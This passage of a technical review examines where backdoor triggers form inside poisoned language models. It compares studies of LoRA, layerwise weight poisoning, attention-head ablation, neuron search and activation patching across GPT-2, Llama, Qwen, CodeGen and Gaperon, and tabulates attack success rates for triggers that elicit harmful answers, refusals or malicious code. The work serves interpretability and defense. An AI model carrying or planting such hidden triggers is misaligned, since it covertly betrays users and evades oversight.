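Which parameters change therefore depends on the attack. Embedding-only backdoors also occur outside classifiers (Khilar cites one in Llama-3-8B), but they work better with rare single-token triggers than with phrases.

### LoRA as a test of the embeddings' role

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to fine-tune large models cheaply, and it often amounts to freezing the embeddings. It leaves each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains a small addition to it:

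$$W' = W + BA.$$

$W$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, $B$ is $d \times r$, and $A$ is $r \times k$, with $r$ much smaller than $d$ and $k$. For a 1,024-by-1,024 matrix and $r = 8$, training adjusts 16,384 numbers instead of about a million. Users normally add $B$ and $A$ to the attention modules, and often to the MLPs, but not to the embedding table.

In a model backdoored this way, the trigger "albert" has the same embedding as before training. If the backdoor is as strong as one from full fine-tuning, it didn't need a change in that embedding, though it would still need the embedding to identify the word. A weak backdoor would be less informative, because LoRA also limits the rank of every change. To test whether freezing the embedding weakened the backdoor, the experimenter would have to train the same model again with the trigger's embedding rows unfrozen and everything else equal.

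Khilar's poisoned models already meet the main condition of this test, since they learned trigger phrases with the embedding table frozen. In one experiment, the backdoor survived even when Khilar also undid the changes to early MLP input weights. These results are strong evidence that a phrase trigger doesn't require changes to the embeddings. But Khilar's triggers, responses and training settings differed from Lamparth and Reuel's, so the results don't rule out that Lamparth and Reuel's training used the embeddings when it could.

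Lamparth and Reuel suggest that applying LoRA only to attention modules should make a model harder to backdoor, because the MLPs would then keep their original weights. They didn't test this, but the backdoor in their toy model was much weaker when the MLPs were frozen, which gives the idea some support.

However, attention can contribute more to trigger detection than the suggestion implies. If a head puts all its attention weight on its own position $i$, its output there is $W_O W_V x_i$, which depends only on the vector at that position. Training $W_V$ or $W_O$ in the first layer can therefore make a head add a marker at "albert", much as a new embedding would. The frozen MLPs still apply nonlinear steps whose outputs later heads can use. For a phrase trigger, attention also has to combine information from the different words, and LoRA on attention modules trains the weights that do this.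 Comparing LoRA on attention alone with LoRA on the MLPs alone, at the same number of trained weights, would test the suggestion directly.

### Training a backdoor into particular layers

Research on BERT initially placed ordinary backdoors late in the network. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2021) argues that when an attacker calculates the training loss only from the last layer's output, the upper layers change most. Li and colleagues compared a text containing the trigger "cf" with the same text containing another rare string. In a model poisoned with Kurita and colleagues' training method, without the embedding surgery, the two versions differed little in the lower layers. They concluded that the backdoor is in the top layers.

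Li and colleagues compared the vectors at a special token at the start of the text, which BERT's classifier uses for its decision. A difference in late layers there need not contradict Lamparth and Reuel, because early layers could still detect the trigger at its own position. The same applies to Anthropic's measurements at the last token.

Li and colleagues wanted to move the backdoor into the early layers so that it would survive the victim's fine-tuning, which mostly alters the upper layers. They attached the classifier to the output of every layer and trained the model so that the classifier gave the attacker's label at each one when the trigger was present. After fine-tuning at a high learning rate, the trigger changed the label of 56.5% of the targeted film-review sentences, compared with 18% for Kurita and colleagues' method and 8.9% in a clean model.

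They also used a two-token trigger, "cf bb", and trained every layer not to respond to either token alone. It worked nearly as well, at 54.5%, while inserting only one of the tokens hardly affected accuracy. This shows that a backdoor can respond specifically to a pair of tokens even when training pushes it into the early layers. But those layers were trained with their own loss, which ordinary data poisoning doesn't provide. The experiment therefore shows what an attacker can arrange, but is weak evidence of where the detector would form in a poisoned GPT-2.

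In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) studied which layers fine-tuning relies on most in chat models. They looked for layers where a model's internal representation changes sharply, using centered kernel alignment, a score that is close to 1 when two layers arrange the same set of inputs in a similar way. For each layer, they averaged its scores against the neighboring layers, and they called the layers with the lowest averages critical.

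In the chat models Liu and colleagues tested, fine-tuning also depended most on these critical layers. When they replaced small groups of layers in a fine-tuned model with the original layers, the loss rose most around the critical ones. The rank correlation between a layer's similarity score and this loss was about −0.85 in LLaMA2-7B-Chat, but between −0.31 and 0.15 in the base version of the same model, which has had no chat training. GPT-2 Medium is also a base model, so the method may not identify its critical layers.

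To test a defense, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models for one pass on data built from 107 harmful instructions. In half the examples, the instruction ended with the trigger "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra" and the answer was harmful. In the other half, the answer was safe. They either trained all layers, froze the five with the highest similarity scores, or froze the five critical layers. The attack success rate (ASR) in the table is the percentage of outputs to which GPT-4 gave the worst harmfulness score.

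| Model | Before the attack | All layers trained | Five non-critical layers frozen | Five critical layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 0% | 35.0% | 17.7% | 9.0% |
| LLaMA2-13B-Chat | 0% | 22.0% | 12.7% | 2.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 5.3% | 74.3% | 51.7% | 42.7% |
| Phi-3-mini, trigger "SUDO" | 1.7% | 67.7% | 46.7% | 16.3% |

Freezing the critical layers was the better defense in every case. Liu and colleagues don't list the frozen layers, but in LLaMA2-7B-Chat the representation shifts most between layers 8 and 14 of 32, a relative depth of about 0.25 to 0.44. On the dataset they used to choose the layers, there were sharp changes at layers 4 and 12. The representation changes little after layer 15. The critical layers are therefore probably in the first half of the model and the non-critical ones in the second half, though many of the critical layers are deeper than the layers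 that stood out in GPT-2 Medium, which were layers 2 to 6 of 24 (relative depths of 0.08 to 0.25). Liu and colleagues give no comparable depths for the other two models.

Freezing the non-critical layers also lowered the ASR substantially, achieving 41% to 72% of the reduction from freezing the critical layers. As in GPT-2 Medium, much of the effect seems to come from freezing anything at all, and only the rest can be evidence that particular layers matter.

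Even that remaining difference may have little to do with triggers. In a separate experiment on ordinary data, Liu and colleagues trained only five layers of LLaMA2-7B-Chat. Over the first 50 steps, training the critical layers reduced the loss faster than training non-critical ones, and almost as fast as training the whole model. Freezing the layers that learn fastest should make the model slower to learn any new behavior, including a backdoor, and one pass over a small dataset leaves little time to catch up. A fairer comparison would train each restricted model until it fits the poisoned examples equally well before measuring the ASR. If the gap disappeared, the non-critical layers would be able to learn a backdoor too, only more slowly.

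## Ablation and patching in larger models backdoored by fine-tuning

Since 2025, several groups have studied the internals of fine-tuned, backdoored models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Most of them report that attention heads are important, whereas Lamparth and Reuel reported that early MLPs are. These results conflict less than they seem to, because most of the newer experiments intervened only on attention heads and so could not have shown that MLPs matter. The main head-ablation study also removed up to 32 heads at once, while the GPT-2 Medium table comes mostly from ablating one module at a time.

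### Removing attention heads from 7-billion-parameter models

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) planted three backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained each with LoRA for 16 passes over 1,000 samples, with a 10% poisoning rate. One backdoor makes the model refuse any request that begins with "Current year: 2024". Another makes it answer harmful requests that contain the word "SUDO". The third makes it label world news as sports in response to a trigger sentence.

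To rank the heads, they averaged each head's output at the last token over triggered prompts. They then pasted this average into runs without the trigger and measured how much more likely the backdoored response became. For a prompt $x$ without the trigger and a backdoored response $y'$ of $|y'|$ tokens, the score of head $j$ in layer $i$ is

$$P(y' \mid x,\ a_{ij} = \bar{a}_{ij})^{1/|y'|} - P(y' \mid x)^{1/|y'|},$$

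where $\bar{a}_{ij}$ is the pasted average. The exponent converts the probability of the whole response into a typical probability per token. If a two-token response normally has a probability of 0.04, and 0.09 with the pasted output, the score is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1.

They then set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero on triggered prompts. The ASR here is the percentage of these prompts that still get the backdoored response.

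| Model and backdoor | Intact | 8 heads removed | 16 removed | 32 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, wrong label | 100% | 95% | 29% | 10% |
| Llama 2, refusal | 100% | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Llama 2, harmful answers | 76% | 12% | 8% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5, wrong label | 92% | 85% | 60% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5, refusal | 100% | 88% | 82% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5, harmful answers | 79% | 77% | 67% | 54% |

Thirty-two heads are about 3% of the total. According to the abstract, removing this share lowers the ASR by over 90%. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues), a version of the paper listed by ICML, repeats the figure. The table shows a drop that large for two of the six backdoors, both in Llama 2.

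Testing components one at a time can miss the role of attention, as the wrong-label backdoor in Llama 2 shows. Removing the top attention head left the attack success rate at 98%, and removing eight heads had little effect, but removing sixteen eliminated most of the backdoor. Attention in GPT-2 Medium may be redundant in the same way.

For the refusal backdoor in Llama 2, the highest-scoring head is in layer 30 of 32. As with Anthropic's measurements, this doesn't show that the model detects the trigger that late, because the scores use only the last token's position. They therefore favor heads that carry the signal or read it out over any heads that combine "Current year" with "2024" at the trigger itself.

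Yu and colleagues also found traces of the trigger much earlier, by training simple classifiers to distinguish triggered from untriggered prompts using only the hidden state at the last token. The classifiers were 90% to 100% accurate from layer 1 onward. Some information about the trigger therefore reaches the end of the prompt by layer 1, but the backdoor may not use it. An ordinary model also represents the words in its prompt, so the classifiers might do nearly as well on a model without the backdoor.

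They also summed the average outputs of the top 32 heads into a single vector. Adding it to the last token's residual stream at layer 5 of Llama 2 raised the share of harmful answers without the trigger from 0% to 85%. Subtracting it at layer 16 lowered the share with the trigger from 76% to 0.4%. Vectors made from random heads had little effect. Because the vector had almost no effect after layer 27, they conclude that it represents a feature of the early and middle layers.

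However, this only shows that modules after layer 5 respond to the vector when it is added there. The intact model may not produce the same signal until a later layer. The highest-scoring head for refusals writes its output at layer 30, where adding the whole vector no longer has any effect, so the vector probably acts by a different route from that head.

*Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that triggers give certain heads highly consistent attention patterns in several models. Such a pattern could help a defender notice a trigger, but it doesn't show whether the heads cause the model's response to it.

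### A critical layer that moved

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, found that the layer a backdoor depends on can change with further training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct so that "Current year: 2024" makes it begin its answers in a sentiment task with "Aha". They then flattened the attention of one head at a time, so that it gave equal weight to every position it can attend to. A flattened head still passes on information but can't select which positions the information comes from.

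In the original backdoored model, the critical layer was layer 18 of 28. Flattening any single head there lowered the ASR, the percentage of triggered inputs that get the backdoored response, by about 40%. As part of a defense, Lin and colleagues trained two more backdoors into the model, with an extra loss term that pulled the new triggers' final representations together. The original trigger's critical layer moved to layer 4, where flattening one head lowered the ASR by 94% on average.

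In relative depth, the location moves from 0.64 to 0.14 for the same trigger in the same model. A backdoor's location therefore depends on the model's training history as well as on the trigger. But the new training also tends to replace the old trigger's response with the new one, so the two measurements may be of different responses.

These results are hard to reconcile with the previous ones. Yu and colleagues used the same base model and almost the same trigger, but removing 32 selected heads lowered the ASR by only 9%. The backdoored responses, the training and the ablation methods all differed, and any of these could explain the gap.

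The reductions for the heads in layer 18 are also suspiciously similar, ranging only from 39.8% to 43.2%. If a few heads were specialized, flattening them should matter far more than flattening their neighbors. The backdoor may depend on all the heads equally, or flattening any head may disrupt the whole layer, because a head may never produce a uniform average over the prompt on ordinary text. Measuring performance on untriggered prompts with heads flattened would help distinguish these explanations.

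### How a strict success measure can mislead

For the refusal backdoor, Yu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model produced the exact sentence "I am sorry. I can not help with that." In an independent reproduction, removing 32 heads from Llama 2 reduced the ASR on new prompts by about a third, to 65%. But 58 of the 256 outputs were variations that began with "We are sorry", which this measure counted as failed attacks. When another language model judged whether each output was a refusal, the ASR was about 99%, so almost all of the apparent reduction came from changes in wording.

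The choice of measure also changed which layer seemed most important. Subtracting the backdoor vector from Llama 2 lowered the original ASR most at layer 20, but 69.5% of the answers there were "Sorry. I can not help with that." Subtracting it at layer 11 gave the most good answers, about ten times as many as at layer 20. A study that used only the fixed sentence would have put the best intervention point at a relative depth of 0.63 instead of 0.34.

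Even at layer 11, only 30% of the answers to triggered prompts were good, compared with an expected 66%. Removing heads also made answers to ordinary prompts worse. In Qwen2.5, this began after removing two heads, and the model started to refuse some harmless requests. Part of the reduction in ASR may therefore come from general damage to the model.

The ASR can also fall because the model has stopped working. In *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), one version of an automated search lowered the ASR to 0%, but the model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, also fell from 72.5% to 0%. Yu, Fu and colleagues recognized this as a collapse of the model rather than a successful removal of the backdoor. An ablation study needs to report the ASR, the quality of answers to triggered prompts, and performance without the trigger, because a location inferred from the ASR alone may be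 one where ablation easily breaks the model.

### A search that includes MLPs

Unlike the head-only experiments, SafeSeek can select MLP neurons. It gives each unit of a model a switch and trains the switches to select a small set of units such that turning them off would remove the backdoor and leave the model behaving normally. The units can be whole attention heads or individual neurons, which here include single outputs of the weight matrices in attention modules.

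Yu, Fu and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They planted the backdoors with LoRA, using eight passes over 1,000 samples and a poisoning rate of 10%. The table shows the effect of removing different kinds of units from a Llama model that refuses requests beginning with "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra". ASR is the percentage of triggered prompts that produce the planted refusal.

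| Units available to the search | Share removed | ASR | ASR on another dataset | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 100% | 72.5% |
| Neurons in attention and MLPs | 0.42% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 72.0% |
| Attention heads only | 3.61% | 6.6% | 14.4% | 72.9% |
| Heads and MLP neurons | 1.37% of heads, 0.59% of neurons | 0.8% | 1.6% | 65.1% |

Answers to triggered prompts also became more like normal ones, which makes the low ASR more credible than if it were based only on the absence of one sentence. Removing heads alone nearly eliminated the backdoor. When the search could also select MLP neurons, it selected fewer heads and achieved a lower ASR, but performance on mathematics fell. The table has no row for MLP neurons alone, so it doesn't show whether removing only them would have worked as well as removing only heads. The 0.42% in the row for neurons is a total for attention and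 MLPs, and it doesn't show how many of those neurons were in early layers.

Attention has to carry the signal from the trigger to the response, so removing some set of heads must destroy the backdoor even if an early MLP detects the trigger. The heads-only result, in which removing 3.61% of the heads was enough, shows how concentrated that route is, but not what the MLPs along it do.

The same problem affects a study that ablates only MLPs. In the three-token example, the detector needed both its head and its MLP, so ablating only one kind of component would have pointed to that kind without showing that the other was unimportant.

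In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) write that earlier analyses show backdoors are usually encoded in specialized attention heads. But the evidence they cite includes experiments by Yu, Zhou and colleagues that tested only attention heads, and work by Lamparth and Reuel that pointed to MLPs.

SafeSeek's search is flexible, so the set of units it finds may be only one of several whose removal disables the backdoor. For truthfulness, Wang and Veitch found that an optimized edit can succeed at many locations. Repeating the search with the selected units excluded would show whether the backdoor has a distinctive location or whether an optimizer can interrupt it at many points.

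Yu, Fu and colleagues also looked for a small part of the network that could produce the backdoor by itself. For the refusal backdoor in Llama, about 1.7% of the units were enough. They produced the refusal on every triggered prompt and almost never without the trigger. That is four times the share whose removal disabled the backdoor. The difference makes sense because removing one necessary component is enough to stop a behavior, while producing it requires all of them. The researchers did not test whether attention heads alone could produce the refusal.

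Another of their backdoors responds to poetic style rather than a phrase, and makes the model misclassify news. If style triggers depend on more widely spread components, disabling the backdoor should require removing more units. Removing 0.14% of the units in Llama lowered the ASR from 100% to 15%, and removing 0.08% in Qwen3 lowered it to 11%. These selections were smaller than those for the refusal phrase, but the backdoor also remained more effective, so the comparison doesn't settle whether style triggers are more spread out.

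### Comments and code structure as triggers

A July 2026 preprint compares trigger types in 61 poisoned versions of CodeGen-350M-mono, a model that writes Python code. The model has 20 layers and 350 million parameters, which makes it nearly the same size as GPT-2 Medium. The experimenters applied LoRA to the attention modules and MLPs of every layer, which gave them 80 groups of trained weights. They varied the poisoning rate from 1% to 20%.

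Three triggers were comments, such as "# audit: security-reviewed". Five were changes to the code's structure, such as renaming a variable or inserting a block that never runs. The response was a line of malicious code, and the ASR measures how often a trigger produced it.

| | Comment triggers | Structural triggers |
|---|---|---|
| ASR | 91% | 31% |
| Ratio of correct to incorrect malicious responses | 268 | 1.25 |
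| Largest weight changes | Attention output weights | MLP input weights |
| Components identified by layer ablation | Concentrated in attention | Spread across MLPs |
| Weight groups restored to remove the backdoor | 10 | 5 |

The comments are fixed phrases, like the trigger in GPT-2 Medium, but the preprint associates them with attention rather than MLPs. Model size alone therefore doesn't explain why newer studies find attention heads. The comparison is between module types, not depths, so it bears more on the "MLP" part of Lamparth and Reuel's claim than on the "early" part.

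Changes to attention output weights alter what heads add to the residual stream, not where they attend, so they don't establish that those heads detect the comment. Changes to MLP input weights are more consistent with a role in detection. But a large weight change may have little effect on the backdoor, so the layer ablations are more direct evidence.

The structural backdoors also seem to detect something less specific. Models trained on one structural trigger responded to unseen structural triggers between 42% and 55% of the time. They had apparently learned to respond maliciously to unusual-looking code. Restoring fewer weight groups was enough to remove these backdoors, but they were much weaker to begin with, so that result alone doesn't show that their mechanism was simpler or more concentrated.

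### Comparing clean and poisoned models

Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025) compared a clean version of Qwen2.5-3B with versions poisoned with either a single-token or a multi-token trigger. They found that attention differed from the clean model mainly in later layers, and that the pattern of differences depended on the type of trigger. Bouger and colleagues summarize this activation-patching study as finding that backdoor signatures concentrate in deeper layers and depend on the trigger's complexity.

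Early layers may detect the trigger even when the differences in attention appear in later layers, because an early trigger signal changes the vectors that later heads receive. For the same reason, differences in attention patterns between single-token and multi-token triggers are weak evidence about where detection first occurs.

Comparing two models also mixes the backdoor with everything else that training changed. In Yu, Fu and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B scored 90.0% on GSM8K before fine-tuning and 80.3% after training with the refusal backdoor. A component that differs between the two models could therefore be involved in the change in mathematical performance or in the response to the trigger.

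A better comparison starts with two models fine-tuned on the same samples, one with the poison and one without. Let $h_p$ and $h_c$ be the activations of the same component in the poisoned and control models, $x$ an ordinary prompt, and $x_t$ the same prompt with the trigger. The change specific to the trigger is then

$$\bigl[h_p(x_t) - h_p(x)\bigr] - \bigl[h_c(x_t) - h_c(x)\bigr].$$

The first bracket removes differences between the models that have the same effect with and without the trigger. The second removes the ordinary effect of adding extra words to a prompt. If a component's activation rises from 2 to 7 in the poisoned model and from 1 to 3 in the control, the remaining difference is 3. That difference could still come from an earlier component, so the experimenter would need to patch or ablate this one to learn what it contributes.

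Bouger and colleagues included a control of this kind when they studied how backdoors can be removed. They used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. In the Qwen and Llama models, they planted eight three-word triggers by continued pretraining, with 1% of the samples poisoned for each trigger. In the Gaperon models, they kept the language-switching triggers from pretraining and added the other types. They then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time.

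In Llama 3.1-8B, removing the backdoor that switches to German also suppressed the one that switches to French, as did removing the backdoors that change text to upper or lower case. Removing one that produces "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French backdoor almost unchanged. Training on the same kind of data without any triggers did not suppress the French backdoor, so the model was not simply forgetting its backdoors. Some removals evidently affect mechanisms that several backdoors share.

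To investigate this, they measured how far each attention head's and MLP's output at the last token moved during removal. For each component $\ell$, let $\bar{d}_i^{(\ell)}$ be the average size of the shift during removal $i$. They compare two removals by adding up the differences over all components:

$$\mathrm{CASD}_{i,j} = \sum_\ell \left|\bar{d}_i^{(\ell)} - \bar{d}_j^{(\ell)}\right|.$$

This score doesn't show which heads or MLPs changed. Suppose one removal shifts a head by 3 and an MLP by 1, while another shifts the head by 1 and the MLP by 3. The score is 4, the same as if the removals differed by 4 in one head and not at all in the MLP. The score also ignores direction, so two removals that shift a head equally far in opposite directions look identical.

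The separate values for each component would be more useful for locating trigger detection, but they too would need careful interpretation, since a head's or MLP's output can shift because its own weights changed or because its input did. The values also cover only the last token, so they could miss a change in detection at the trigger's position.

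## Activation patching in models backdoored during pretraining

The Gaperon models allow a clearer comparison across sizes than the fine-tuned models do. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) trained three sizes from scratch on English, French and code for *Gaperon*: 1B (actually 1.5 billion parameters), 8B and 24B. They planted the Latin phrase from our first example of a backdoor, which switches English text to French, and another that switches it to German. Each phrase appeared in 25,600 samples, and each model saw each sample once among its 2 to 4 trillion training tokens.

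The triggers work well at every model size. The French trigger switches the language of 91.2% of test texts in the 1B model, 98.9% in the 8B model and 99.3% in the 24B model, and the German trigger's rate is at most 1.6 points lower. All three models use the same tokenizer, so they split the triggers into the same tokens. Besides being larger, the 24B model has a different architecture and was trained on only half as many tokens as the 8B model.

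The Gaperon models learned their triggers while all their layers were still changing, whereas fine-tuning adjusts a finished model. If a trigger detector forms in the early layers of a Gaperon model, fine-tuning won't necessarily put one in the same place. Godey and colleagues poisoned the whole family, so there is no otherwise identical clean model for comparison. The two patching studies of these models instead compare prompts within a single poisoned model.

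### Depth in the 1B, 8B and 24B models

For *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier and colleagues made ten fake Latin triggers per language, with the same number of tokens in each word as the real one. They put a real or fake trigger after 1,000 English passages and measured the probability of $y$, the first token of a French or German continuation. Then they repeated the run with the fake trigger, but pasted in the residual stream from the run with the real one, at one layer and one token position at a time. The score is the gain in log-probability:

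$$\Delta = \log p(y \mid \text{fake trigger, patched}) - \log p(y \mid \text{fake trigger}).$$

A patch that raises the probability of the first French token from 1% to 20% scores $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$. The fake triggers also look like Latin, so a high score reflects that the model recognizes the particular phrase rather than responding to Latin in general.

They report that the trigger representation forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the model, across both languages and all three sizes. Their results for each model are less uniform:

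| Model | Layers | Trigger | Where the signal settles at the last trigger token | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 16 | French | Early layers | Up to 25% |
| 1B | 16 | German | Around layer 12 | About 75% |
| 8B | 32 | Both | Roughly layers 2 to 4 | 7.5–12.5% |
| 24B | 40 | Both | Layers 4 to 7 | 10–17.5% |

The German trigger in the 1B model doesn't fit the stated range. Its signal first appears at a token in the middle of the trigger and reaches the last trigger token only around layer 12, whereas 25% of this model's depth is layer 4. The first appearance may fall within the range, but counting it would give "forms" a different meaning for this trigger than for the others. Lasnier and colleagues discuss the exception and suggest that an attention head copies the signal from one position to the other.

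If so, the late layer could be where the model carries the trigger signal forward rather than where it detects the trigger. But at a token in the middle of the trigger, the model has read only part of the phrase. Either that part is enough to start the switch to German, or the first stage marks a fragment and the model recognizes the whole phrase much later. Giving the 1B model only the first words of the German trigger would help distinguish these possibilities. Weak learning of the trigger probably doesn't explain the exception, since the trigger works on 89.6% of texts. German makes up less than 1% of the training data, according to Antoun and colleagues, but the two larger models also saw little German and show no such delay.

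In the other five combinations of model and trigger, the signal forms early. It is less clear whether it forms at a fixed proportion of the model's depth or within a fixed number of layers. Lasnier and colleagues lean toward a fixed number of layers because the signal in the 24B model still forms in the first few. However, it forms later there than in the 8B model, both by layer number and as a proportion of depth, and the difference in architecture could be the reason. In GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, the proportions from the 8B and 24B models would correspond to about layers 2 to 4, and the layer numbers to about layers 2 to 7. Both ranges are close to the layers where ablating an MLP mattered most (2, 3, 4 and 6).

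The boundaries are approximate because Lasnier and colleagues give no numerical threshold for when a representation counts as formed. They also patched the whole residual stream, which contains the outputs of both attention and MLPs, so the experiment shows roughly at which layer the signal forms but not which kind of module produced it.

A separate search for important attention heads found that three to six of the ten most important heads for a trigger were also among the ten most important for ordinary text in the target language. By chance, the overlap would average less than one head. In the 8B model, most of the trigger heads are in the upper third of the network, well after the layers where the signal forms, so they probably carry the signal or help to read it out.

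### The French trigger's route through the 8B model

Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 8B model in more detail. They added its nine tokens to the end of 100 English prompts, so the model predicted the next word from the position of the last trigger token. In most tests, they corrupted the trigger with random noise and scored each restored activation by its recovery, the share of the preference for French that it brought back. Layer numbers below count from 0.

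Restoring the residual stream at all nine trigger positions gave about 100% recovery from layer 0 onward. The paper concludes that the embeddings already contain all the information about the trigger, which is true no matter how the model works. The trigger can't affect the text before it, so restoring all nine positions makes the rest of the computation identical to the triggered run. Recovery therefore has to be 100% at any layer, whether or not the model has recognized the phrase by then. The result confirms that the patching procedure works, but it isn't evidence that the embeddings detect the trigger.

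Restoring only the last position is more informative. Recovery was about 0% through layer 2, passed 50% at layers 4 to 5, and reached about 90% at layers 7 to 8. The signal therefore seems to arrive at the last position mainly over layers 3 to 7 (the fourth to eighth of 32). Only attention can move it there from the other eight tokens.

Kulumba and colleagues patched each of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 separately, and the largest recovery from any single head was about 3%. The top ten heads together accounted for only 20% to 25%. When the trigger's nine tokens were in random order, all 128 effects were close to zero, so the small effects seem to depend on the trigger.

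Most of the signal remains unattributed, however. Some of it may come from the many weaker heads, from layer 7, or from MLPs. Patching one head at a time can also understate that head's contribution. In the three-token example, restoring the head's output while the last word stays corrupted gives a score of 1, below the threshold of 1.8. Recovery would therefore be zero, even though the detector can't work without that head.

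They also blocked attention to the trigger tokens by zeroing their keys and values, the vectors that attention reads from earlier positions. Layers 0 and 17 were critical. Blocking layer 0 alone prevented the switch to French, even though later layers could still attend to the trigger tokens. The model may need the first layer to start joining the pieces of each Latin word. But interfering with the first layer tends to damage everything a model does, so this result would be more convincing if they had also tested ordinary text under the same block.

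After layer 7, the last position carries the signal to the end of the model. Restoring MLPs in layers 5 to 30 at that position had no positive effect, but restoring the MLP in the last layer recovered about 62% of the preference for French. This MLP is part of the readout and converts a signal that formed much earlier, since restoring the residual stream at the last position had already recovered about 90% by layers 7 to 8. The attention module in layer 17 restored another 22%, with large variation between prompts, and its role is unclear.

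Looking for French representations would have given a misleading location for the trigger signal. Kulumba and colleagues trained a classifier at each layer to distinguish French from English text. The classifiers labeled the triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and later layers, and confidently labeled them as French only at the last layer. They conclude that the signal travels along directions orthogonal to the model's ordinary representation of French. The evidence for this is limited, because the classifiers learned from only 30 sentence pairs and the direction for French was inconsistent across sentences after layer 5. But the patching results don't depend on that geometry, and they show that the signal is present in layers where the classifiers label the prompts as English.

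In the reverse experiment, they started from a triggered run and corrupted only the last position. Doing this at any layer removed the French response, which they take as evidence that no parallel route exists. The result is almost guaranteed in the last layers because the model predicts the next word from that position. It is more surprising in the first layers, since the heads of layers 3 to 7 could still read the other eight trigger tokens. The last token's own vector seems to matter, perhaps because it affects where heads attend, or because a later module combines it with the heads' output. However, the test used random noise in the first layers, which can also prevent a position from working at all.

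### Random noise or neutral words

In 6 of 10 test cases, the noise made the model produce repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags instead of English. Kulumba and colleagues therefore repeated some measurements on 30 prompts, replacing the trigger's embeddings with those of common words such as "the" and "of". This also removes the trigger but still lets the model process the text normally.

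Restoring the last position at layers 7, 15 and 31 gave recoveries within about three percentage points of each other under the two kinds of corruption. The results for the last MLP were equally close. At layer 3, however, recovery was 1% with random noise and 47% with neutral words.

The lower baseline with neutral words (a median logit difference of −2.4, against −0.9 with noise) accounts for only part of this gap. With the triggered median of 5.5, a recovery of 1% on the noise scale corresponds to a patched value of about −0.84. On the neutral-word scale, the same value would be

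$$\frac{-0.84 - (-2.4)}{5.5 - (-2.4)} = \frac{1.56}{7.9} \approx 20\%.$$

The score of 47% corresponds to a logit difference of about 1.3, so the patched model favored French in one case and English in the other.

Kulumba and colleagues explain that noise gives the attention heads in layers 4 to 7 meaningless input from the trigger positions, which prevents the restored signal from getting through. When neutral words replace the trigger instead, those heads can work normally but can't collect the missing parts of the trigger. Whatever restored the preference for French must therefore have been in the last position's vector by the end of layer 3, when nearly half of the usable signal had arrived.

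Kulumba and colleagues write that the midpoint falls at layers 4 to 5 regardless of the type of corruption, but a recovery of 47% at layer 3 would put it close to layer 3. This earlier midpoint also helps reconcile the two studies, which examined the same model. Lasnier and colleagues found that the signal forms in the first 7.5% to 12.5% of the 8B model, and layer 3 is the fourth of its 32 layers, at 12.5%. Their fake triggers are more like neutral words than noise, since both fake triggers and neutral words leave the model with text it can process.

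The two studies disagree more about German. Kulumba and colleagues left out the German trigger because its patching curves were too noisy to interpret, and they suspect that the 8B model doesn't know enough German. But Lasnier and colleagues report a clean, early signal for it in the 8B model, and the trigger switches 98.3% of texts to German. The disagreement may come from the measures, since one study compared the average logits of fixed sets of typical words, while the other used the first token of an actual German continuation for each prompt.

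### Order of words and order of tokens

The trigger's sensitivity to order gives some idea of how the model assembles it. Kulumba and colleagues tested all six orders of the three words, keeping the tokens within each word in place:

| Order of the three words | Switches to French |
|---|---|
| A B C (original) | 98.9% |
| B A C | 96.6% |
| C A B | 96.4% |
| B C A | 96.4% |
| A C B | 96.2% |
| C B A (reversed) | 69.8% |

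When they instead scrambled all nine tokens across the words, the model favored French on only 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact trigger. Trigger detection therefore depends much more on the order of tokens within a word than on the order of the words.

Kulumba and colleagues propose that attention heads first assemble each word and then add the three words together at the last position. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, which would explain why four of the rearrangements work almost as well as the original. They suggest that fully reversing the words puts them in positions that later heads haven't learned to handle.

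C B A is the only order that keeps no pair of words in the original sequence. In B C A, for example, B still comes before C. No single word's position can explain the drop for C B A, because C also comes first in C A B, B is also in the middle in A B C, and A also comes last in B C A, yet all three of those orders work. The model may therefore use some information about relative order, with one correctly ordered pair usually being enough. The reversed phrase still works on most texts, so this information helps but isn't essential.

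The rearrangements also show that the trigger works whichever of its three words comes last. They can't show whether the model needs all three words. Leaving one out would test this and show whether the model recognizes a combination or responds to each Latin word separately, as the model poisoned with "James Bond" partly did.

### What the patches show about early MLPs

These results seem at first to contradict the claim that early MLPs detect the trigger. The signal forms in the early layers, but the modules that Kulumba and colleagues identify there are attention heads, and the only MLP with a large effect is in the last layer.

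The evidence is fairly strong that no single MLP detects the trigger at the last position. If one MLP there turned the collected words into a trigger signal, restoring its output should bring back much of the French response, because that output already contains the result of the earlier computation. Instead, restoring MLPs in layers 5 to 30 had negative effects, between −5% and −20%, which Kulumba and colleagues attribute to inserting an activation into an otherwise corrupted run. A mismatch that large could hide a small positive contribution, but probably not a complete detector.

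The evidence is weaker for the MLPs in layers 0 to 4, which matter most for the early-MLP claim. Kulumba and colleagues plot these MLPs' effects without stating the values. They do say that the last MLP's effect is three times the next-largest component's, which is consistent with attention in layer 17, at 22%, being second. So no single MLP in layers 0 to 4 can have restored much more than a fifth of the preference for French, though several could have contributed together.

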